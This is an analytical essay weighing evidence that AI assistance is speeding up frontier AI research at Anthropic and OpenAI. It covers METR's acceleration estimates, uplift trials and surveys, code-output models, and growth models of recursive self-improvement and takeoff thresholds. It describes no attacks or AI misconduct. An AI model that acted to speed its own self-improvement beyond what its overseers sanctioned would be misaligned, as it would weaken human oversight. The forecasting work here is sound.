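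The AECI may slightly overstate recent progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on the data, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year. Dividing by the speed-up of 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both the AECI and Epoch AI's public index, but Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on the AECI and 173 on Epoch AI's index, down from 174 in early November. If that whole gap opened after October 2025, it accounts for about 6 of the 29 points a year, and the speed-up on Epoch AI's scale would be nearer 1.5, which is still a large acceleration.

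### Why faster compute growth is an unlikely cause

METR says it is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had the company's figures for the compute used in each kind of training.

Steady growth in compute is already part of the old trend, so compute could have made the trend steeper only by growing faster. Suppose, for illustration, that more compute and better algorithms had each been multiplying effective compute by 4 a year, or by 16 together, and that AECI points follow the logarithm of effective compute. Doubling the slope would then require effective compute to grow by a factor of $16^2 = 256$ a year. If algorithms still contributed a factor of 4, compute would have to contribute the other 64. A change from 4-fold to 64-fold growth would be hard to miss in a company's own records. Any realistic numbers would also require a large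 jump in compute growth.

A later disclosure from Anthropic fits METR's conclusion. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, often far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the models below that threshold included some that advanced the frontier. But McCandlish's statement doesn't cover every model, and one unusually large model could have pushed up the whole trend.

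### A jump from one larger model

The obvious candidate is Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a new tier above Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest family of models. A jump in the middle of a short record can look like a steeper slope. For example, scores might rise for a year at the old rate of 15 points, with one extra jump of 9 points halfway through. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would have a slope of 28.5, close to the 29 on METR's chart, even though the underlying pace never changed.

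Testing this requires looking at the models on either side of the jump. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue for a jump at Mythos and no other change. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out, since they continue upward too steeply after the jump, and adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

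dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a new slope at Mythos. The slope afterwards came out at 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 if the change begins ten weeks later to allow for the time researchers need to put a new model to use. So a jump can absorb part of the acceleration and leave most of it standing.

Newer scores support the same conclusion. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) cites an Anthropic post that gives an internal model from November an AECI of 186.3. One reader there puts the gain over Anthropic's best internal model of September at 4.5 points in about two months, or 27 a year. If progress had returned to its old rate after Mythos, the expected gain would have been about 2.5 points. A difference of two points between two noisy scores is weak evidence against a one-time jump at Mythos.

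By dprkay's fit, Anthropic's smaller Opus models, taken without Mythos, have been gaining 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line, and would eventually overtake it at that rate. dprkay suspects that Anthropic trains the Opus models partly on the output of Mythos, a technique called distillation, which would help them catch up quickly but only temporarily. Some of the company's measured speed-up may therefore fade even if its best models keep improving at the same rate.

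### A late reasoning speed-up

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer began in 2024, has a different explanation, and it needs no internal data. The 2024 trend break, in this account, belonged to OpenAI, whose models sped up and then dominated the record scores. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024. They have one in late 2025, and it looks much the same, a sudden doubling of the slope with a roughly straight line on either side.

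Nobody credited the first doubling to AI assistance, because the AI agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist asks why the second doubling should have a different cause. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI did. This would also explain why the industry as a whole hasn't doubled its pace twice.

Reinforcement learning can produce gains of the right size. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's December post, lists each model's AECI score next to its pretraining loss. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and a lower loss means better predictions.

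| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two are equally good at predicting text. That gap equals a year of Anthropic's progress at its old pace. GPT-4.5 has a better base model than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but it still scores below o1 and o3. Whatever OpenAI added after pretraining therefore raised scores more than a better base model did.

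Anthropic's pace before its break is harder to reconcile with nostalgebraist's account. Epoch AI found that record scores rose 14 points a year after o1, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A company that had not yet adopted reasoning should have improved at close to the lower rate. But Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI within eight months, or 15 points a year, and METR's chart implies the same rate. Epoch's index and the AECI agree closely on o1 and to within about 2 points on o3, so a point represents roughly the same improvement on both in this range. Anthropic seems to have been improving at the reasoning-era pace before its break, and then to have doubled that pace.

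nostalgebraist could answer that the last of the three Sonnets already had a reasoning mode, so that the supposed "before" includes some of the "after". All three also had almost the same pretraining loss, so their gains came from later training. And on the public index nostalgebraist puts Anthropic's earlier slope only a little above OpenAI's. The late arrival of reinforcement learning probably did contribute, above all in late 2025, but it looks too small to be the whole of a change from 15 points a year to 29.

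### Pretraining loss

If reinforcement learning were the only thing that had improved faster, base models should have carried on at their old pace. At OpenAI they did not. In November the company published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not trained on. The measure is the logarithm of perplexity, the average surprise per token (a word or piece of a word) over a text of $N$ tokens:

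$$\ln \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the figures. The measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year before the bend and about 14% a year after it.

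The sevenfold figure and METR's factor of two are on different scales, so comparing their sizes is not very informative. Thirteen models is also a small sample for dating a bend in the curve. Larger base models, better data or a new design could each lower the loss, with or without help from AI, and the published curve does not show how much each contributed.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied with his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss a useful research tool but points out that it omits everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. A company can also change its measured loss by altering its training mix or the test format, as oaoage reports from the same post. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare how fast the curves fall but not how low they are.

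Anthropic's curve bears on the late-reasoning account. The loss of its November internal model dropped sharply, according to 机器之心, and the model's AECI rose. So at least the latest gain came partly from a better base model. The pattern may have been different earlier in the year. One of Seth Lifland's readers infers from the chart that Mythos Preview and the later Mythos 5 share the same pretraining, which would mean that the gain between them came only from later training.

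### How much of the research AI does

The remaining explanation is that AI itself is speeding up the research. One source of evidence is an index Anthropic published in September 2026, which divides its research and engineering into 378 kinds of task. AI led 1% of them in March and 26% in August, but had not fully automated any.

That is a steep rise in five months, but 26% of the kinds of task may be more or less than 26% of the work. If the two were equal, and AI did its share instantly while people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long as before, a speed-up of $1/0.74$, or 1.35. Larger gains have to come from AI helping with the tasks that people still lead. The last tasks matter so much because the limit would be 10-fold if AI did 90% of the work and 100-fold if it did 99%.

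In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extrapolated the index to estimate when AI could replace a company's research staff, and arrived at late 2027. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be automated as readily as the first ones. No kind of task has been fully automated yet, so the index contains no data on how long the final step takes.

OpenAI's report of November 18, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

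The overall improvement is faster than it may appear. The odds of success rose from about 0.30 to 1 (23%) to about 0.85 to 1 (46%) in seven months, a factor of 2.9. If each doubling of a task's length halves those odds, which is only a guess for this kind of work, the time horizon doubled about one and a half times, or once every four and a half months. This is close to the benchmark trend, though Naam found much slower growth between June and October at 80% reliability. The time horizon is still far below those in METR's tests, as Naam pointed out.

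The mix of tasks also changes over time, because staff give agents the tasks they think an agent might manage, and they revise that judgement as the models improve. The success rate understates progress if staff start assigning more ambitious tasks, and overstates it if they learn to assign only the tasks that suit an agent.

### A loop that feeds itself

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80%. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence. Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Lifland and colleagues translate the guess into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This matches a simple calculation, since a 1.9-fold acceleration on the AECI is an extra 0.9, and 80% of that is about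 0.7.

Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 requires a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra assumes that the rate at which a company finds better algorithms is proportional to $L^{1/2}E^{1/2}$, where $L$ is research labour and $E$ is compute for experiments. If $E$ is unchanged and algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, labour must have risen 4- to 9-fold. Allowing for easy ideas running out, she guesses that the increase today is about 10-fold.

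A tenfold gain in labour is plausible only if AI greatly helps with the three-quarters of tasks that people still led in August. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, doubts such a gain, citing OpenAI's report. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so its researchers should be getting a similar boost. Their use of AI and the amount of code they write have each risen about tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off.

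Grendel1209's point is somewhat persuasive, since researchers use experiments to turn ideas into better models. But a shortage of compute for experiments could also explain the flat count. In Cotra's formula, extra labour still helps when $E$ is fixed, because researchers choose and design each experiment better. Nobody has reported how much OpenAI's researchers learned from each experiment, so it is unclear whether this happened there.

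The timing is a bigger problem for the loop as an explanation. Anthropic's faster trend began in October 2025, and five months later AI still led only 1% of the kinds of task in the company's index. AI could have helped without leading, but something else probably started the acceleration. METR agrees that other factors likely influenced the speed-up of late 2025. By dprkay's reading, several of the Anthropic researchers METR quotes had their own explanations. Two mentioned hiring, and a third preferred one unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

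If AI contributed little to the acceleration in late 2025 but accounted for most of it a year later, then either the rate of progress has been rising all along, or another cause faded as AI's contribution grew. A single straight line since October 2025 can't distinguish the two. dprkay leans towards a rising rate, with progress at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and about 2 times only recently. That would look like the start of a loop. However, scores rose at 27 points a year between September and November, no faster than the average of the preceding year, which is evidence against a rising rate. But AI help takes months to show up in a finished model, so the large rise in AI-led work over the summer may not have affected the scores yet.

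Based on this evidence, I think the speed-up has several causes. Reinforcement learning and perhaps hiring plausibly started it, Mythos added a jump, and AI assistance increasingly helps sustain it. There is decent evidence that AI assistance contributes, but only thin evidence that its effect is already compounding.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations imply the same results for 2026 but different results for 2027. The projections in the table start from the November internal model's AECI of 186.3, and the one for the loop assumes that the slope rises by another 50%.

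| Explanation | AECI growth in the next year | Score in November 2027 | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jump from Mythos | About 15 points | 201 | Smaller models catch up with the largest and then slow down |
| Late reinforcement learning | About 29 points, slowing later | 215 | Other late adopters speed up too, however little AI their researchers use |
| A self-feeding loop | About 44 points | 230 | Progress follows AI use by a few months, and rises again after each stronger model |

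Gaps of 14 or 15 points are large compared with the usual disagreement between indexes, so a year should be enough to tell the three apart, and six months might be. The causes could also be mixed. A score of 208, for example, would fit a jump followed by some lasting acceleration.

Slower growth would not refute the loop if compute for experiments ran short, or if Anthropic decided to hold back, so the last column may prove more useful than the scores. A company could also test for the loop directly by giving a new model to half its research teams a few months before the others and comparing what they discover. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, the analysis behind that finding was redacted.

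### Numbers a company produces about itself

Internal measures are best at showing change within one company because, as with METR's human times, an error that affects every score equally doesn't change the slope. They are much less reliable for comparing companies or interpreting small differences. Anthropic's documents give Mythos 5.2 an AECI of 177.12 and Fable 5.2 an AECI of 179.4. The 2.3-point difference equals a month of progress at the current pace, but a reader of Seth Lifland's post suspects that the weighting changed between the two scores.

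Activity is easier to measure than results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in the lines of code each of its engineers contributed per day by the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work also have problems. In a May review, METR found that Anthropic's employee survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people answer such questions poorly.

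The companies have conflicting interests in what these measurements show. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR worked there, which gave it a reason to want evidence of rapid progress. Its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down, and a finding of dangerous acceleration would support that call. But the company had a reason to play down the speed-up, because its safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold.

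The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

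## Experiments and surveys on AI-assisted developers

Whether Anthropic has crossed its warning threshold depends partly on its uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work of a person or team. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same people would have done without AI. Researchers have estimated it by randomly withholding AI, by surveying people, and by comparing output before and after AI adoption. Their results range from a slowdown in early 2025 to a fourfold gain a year later, and better models explain only part of the difference.

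### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the most careful experiment, which is now out of date. METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 with 16 open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

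Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. METR measured the percentage change in completion time:

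$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

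Earlier studies had found gains, but most used artificial exercises or counted output. In one, developers using AI built a very basic web server 56% faster, but the task was probably similar to much of the models' training data. Others counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise because AI writes longer code or because people split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

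Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, and the team warned against applying the result to other kinds of work or later models. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, for example. The slowdown is weak evidence about AI at the end of 2026, but the gap between what developers believed and what the study measured still matters for anyone who relies on surveys.

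### Developers who refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but the estimate for the returning developers was far from the original slowdown.

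METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost the people who expected to gain most. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

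If developers keep a few tasks out of the trial, METR can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, seven take 9 hours each and three take 2 hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 10%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people more reluctant to give up AI. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this type of trial can no longer show by how much.

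The problem gets worse as AI improves, because participants lose more by working without it. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also assign each person to work either with or without AI throughout. That would prevent people from holding back tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that assigned AI by person and avoided most refusals by recruiting researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them two months of access to Claude Code, its programming agent. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers, though six months is a short time to produce a research paper. The design also leaves out the keenest users, and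 people who had not adopted the tools by March 2026 may benefit least from them.

### What people report about themselves

Surveys are cheap to run, and respondents don't have to give up AI to take part. In the most detailed one, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed their work. METR distinguished speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) from value (how much more useful work people were producing). A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but this would add little value if the chart hardly mattered to the project.

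The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

METR's staff reported lower gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for overconfidence. It also looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

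Anthropic's surveys cover people much closer to frontier research. In February 2026 the company published estimates from 16 employees who had used Claude Opus 4.6. They reported productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%. Both figures could be right, because a company whose programmers work much faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

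Anthropic reports that when it polled 130 people from its research teams in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some low-value extra work, but Anthropic still thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one of 18 researchers surveyed considered Mythos Preview a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist.

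METR criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, used in the company's February risk report, for its small sample and coarse answer options. In its May review, METR also objected to the framing of the questions and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It faulted the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It recommends surveying managers as well as the people doing the work, since managers may have a more grounded view of what a team produces.

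Developers in the 2025 trial thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they were working at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. As a rough correction for overconfidence, dividing by that factor would reduce METR's 2x to about 1.3x and the 4x at Anthropic to about 2.7x. But the size of the error could easily have changed since 2025, because people now have much more experience with AI and use it differently.

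### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's merged code, meaning code accepted into its shared codebase, rose eightfold, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of that code. Line counts overstate productivity, but METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued in July that the rise still implies a researcher uplift of more than 2x. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

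Kwa starts with a standard economic formula in which research output $Y$ depends on code $C$ and all other work $N$:

$$Y = C^{\alpha} N^{1-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If researchers produce eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, overall output rises by a factor of $8^{\alpha}$. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding, which gives $8^{1/2}$, or about 2.83. The result is sensitive to that share, falling to 2 if it is one third and to about 1.7 if it is a quarter.

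This formula also assumes that researchers keep dividing their time as they did before. Kwa therefore tries a more general version with an elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily extra code can replace other work. If AI makes each hour of coding $\beta$ times as productive, the researcher uplift $U$ and the increase in code $M$ are

$$U = \left(\alpha\beta^{\sigma-1} + 1 - \alpha\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad M = \beta^{\sigma}U^{1-\sigma}$$

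Setting $M = 8$ and $\alpha = 1/2$ gives the following results. The middle row is the simple formula above.

| How well code replaces other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately ($\sigma = 1$) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Well ($\sigma = 2$) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time to that other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to produce that much code.

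The model counts every line as equally useful, which overstates the uplift. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. With Kwa's central estimate of 1.83, eight times as many lines would be 4.4 times as much useful code, for an uplift of about 2.1. Nate Rush, who worked on that trial, suggested in response to Kwa that the increase in useful code would be closer to 2.5-fold if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value. The same formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

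Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the recent growth. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and in Kwa's experience the newer AI models are not much wordier. The model also assumes AI helps only with code, which makes its estimate too low. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5x.

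### When code is not the bottleneck

A team may already have all the code it can use, and be short of good ideas, computing power or people to check the work. But researchers wrote eight times as much code, which under Kwa's model rules out the extreme case, where extra code is worthless without a matching amount of other work. In that case, they would have spent the time they saved on the other work. Since that work already took up half their time, they could at most have doubled it, and they would have had no reason to write more than twice as much code.

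That answer assumes people spend their time where it helps research most. They may write extra code because it has become easy or enjoyable, or because colleagues notice it. Kwa's model of a single researcher also leaves out code review. Someone else usually has to approve code, so a programmer who submits twice as much saves their own time but takes up more of a colleague's.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30%, but had no statistically significant effect on the number of tasks finished and put into use. Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished tasks. These tasks had not become larger either, judging by how long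 a model predicted each would take an engineer. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites similar figures from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual output was still up, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per submitted change had grown several times faster.

Companies that build AI may handle this better than the average firm, since they use the tools more intensively and can redesign their work around them. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck there too, and that its staff have far more new ideas than it can pursue. But the company also has Claude check every code change before it is merged. In a test on past code, Claude's reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. If AI takes over more of the reviewing,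 more of the extra code could become finished work.

### Records in training a small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. It avoids the problem of counting code because contestants can win only by training the model faster. METR (2026) analysed the contest's records in April and found that 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

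Four of those records credit an AI system alongside a person. One came from merging several steps of a calculation to speed it up, and another came from discovering that the code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea or a breakthrough. This doesn't count much against AI, because recent human records were similar, and shallow or moderate improvements account for a factor of about 21 in the overall speed-up. Deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of 1.5, although one of them, a training method called Muon, was later used to train much larger models.

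The records don't show how much AI sped up the work. Nobody disclosed how much computing power the AI systems used, how many of their attempts failed or how much a person guided them. In July, METR (2026) warned that reports of AI contributions to problems like this favour successes and are hard to compare with human effort.

Anthropic runs a more controlled test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. However, the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, whereas the speedrun's contestants had already made most of the easy gains in their code. METR suggests starting AI agents from an old speedrun record to compare their progress directly with what people achieved from the same point.

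### Where the methods agree

Random assignment gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but experiments lose the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Surveys include those people but rely on their guesses about how the work would have gone without AI. Counting output requires neither random assignment nor guesses, but the kind of output can change as the amount grows.

Researchers can reduce that last problem by estimating how long the finished work would have taken a person. METR (2026) had an AI model do this for 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff, and found time savings between 1.5-fold and 13-fold. Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It found that on a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Both estimates still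 include work that people might not have done by hand at all.

Despite these differences, the second METR trial, the surveys and Anthropic's code counts all suggest that uplift has grown since early 2025. The known bias in the trial makes its estimate too low. The gains also tend to be smaller on measures closer to useful results. Respondents to METR's survey reported larger gains in speed than in value, and the companies that Chen and Stratton studied wrote more code without finishing significantly more tasks.

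I think AI most plausibly gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of 2 to 3 times by mid-2026, though it could be less than 2. Kwa's estimate and the corrected survey figure both fall in that range, but each depends on a guess that could be wrong by half. These estimates measure uplift to people's work, so they are not directly comparable with METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast.

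## Growth models of AI research

Growth models relate how much AI helps people with their work to how fast AI models improve. They also give a condition for whether a speed-up compounds, holds or fades, but it depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

### Research effort and diminishing returns

The standard model comes from a 1995 paper on innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, so that when $A$ doubles, a company needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Let $R$ be research effort, which combines researchers, AI assistance and compute for experiments. Leaving out a constant, efficiency grows at the rate

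$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ were zero, a team of constant size would improve its algorithms by the same percentage every year. With a positive $\beta$, that team's percentage gains shrink as $A$ rises, so steady progress takes ever more effort. Farming and chipmaking have both progressed for decades with growing research budgets.

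When growth is steady, the ratio between the growth of efficiency and the growth of effort is the return to research, $r$:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } R}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, a company that doubles its research effort every year improves its algorithms by about 41% a year ($2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$). In the simplest case, where $\lambda = 1$, $r$ is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research to date doubles.

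### When AI does the research

If AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips, each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But each doubling also takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before, so with twice the workforce it takes $2^{1/r - 1}$ times as long. That factor is about 1.35 if $r$ is 0.7 and about 0.82 if $r$ is 1.4. The table uses an invented figure of four months for the first doubling.

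| Doubling of efficiency | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Second | 5.4 months | 4 months | 3.3 months |
| Third | 7.2 months | 4 months | 2.7 months |
| Tenth | 58 months | 4 months | 0.7 months |
| All ten together | 18 years | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |

At $r = 1.4$, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only about 5.6 times as long as the first, or 22 months. Taken literally, the model implies infinite efficiency by then. But the twentieth doubling would have to take less than three days, and a large model takes weeks or months to train. Very fast takeoffs became less likely when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their forecasting model account for training time in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some algorithms also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses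 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. As the remaining gains run out, $r$ falls, so the 22 months are better read as the time within which progress would hit some limit.

The threshold stays at $r = 1$ for any $\lambda$, but duplicated work makes progress accelerate less above the threshold and slow less below it. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r = 1.4$, each doubling takes 0.91 times as long as the last.

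Progress can also be very fast below the threshold. Replacing a few thousand people with a huge number of AI researchers would speed up progress at once, even if the pace then declined. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this initial speedup from compounding improvement by using a "reproduction number" like the one for epidemics. Above 1, an improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations of models, while below 1 its effects die away. A company could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, or make rapid progress for years without reaching it.

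### What r might be

Cunningham and colleagues estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research staff and chips. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives $r = \ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$, on the boundary.

That result is only as reliable as the estimate of algorithmic progress. The threefold figure covers pretraining, and the paper cites estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole training process. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 times a year. The last column of the table divides each estimate by the same threefold growth in research effort.

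| Estimate | Algorithmic progress per year | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6x | 0.4 |
| Pretraining | 3x | 1.0 |
| Whole training process, lower estimate | 3.5x | 1.1 |
| Whole training process, higher estimate | 10x | 2.1 |
| MIRI, catching up with earlier models | 16–60x | 2.5–3.7 |

The middle three rows put $r$ between 1 and about 2. They are more relevant than the two extremes, which don't measure progress at the frontier. Gundlach's figure leaves out better data and any gain that needs a larger model. MIRI's measures how quickly the cost of matching an existing model falls, and matching a model is easier than advancing the frontier because the methods have already spread.

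However, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If companies are putting in far more effort for the same progress, $r$ is lower than the table suggests.

The boundary at $r = 1$ also assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Effort may grow by less than that, because AI can't do every part of research and experiments need chips too, or by more, because better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as cheaper to run. If each doubling of efficiency brings $s$ doublings of effort, progress speeds itself up when $r \times s > 1$.

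Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI to estimate $s$. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, so with $r = 1$, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave developers no clear uplift. If uplift then rose to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported, each point added about 9% to research effort. That makes $s$ about 0.56, well below the level required.

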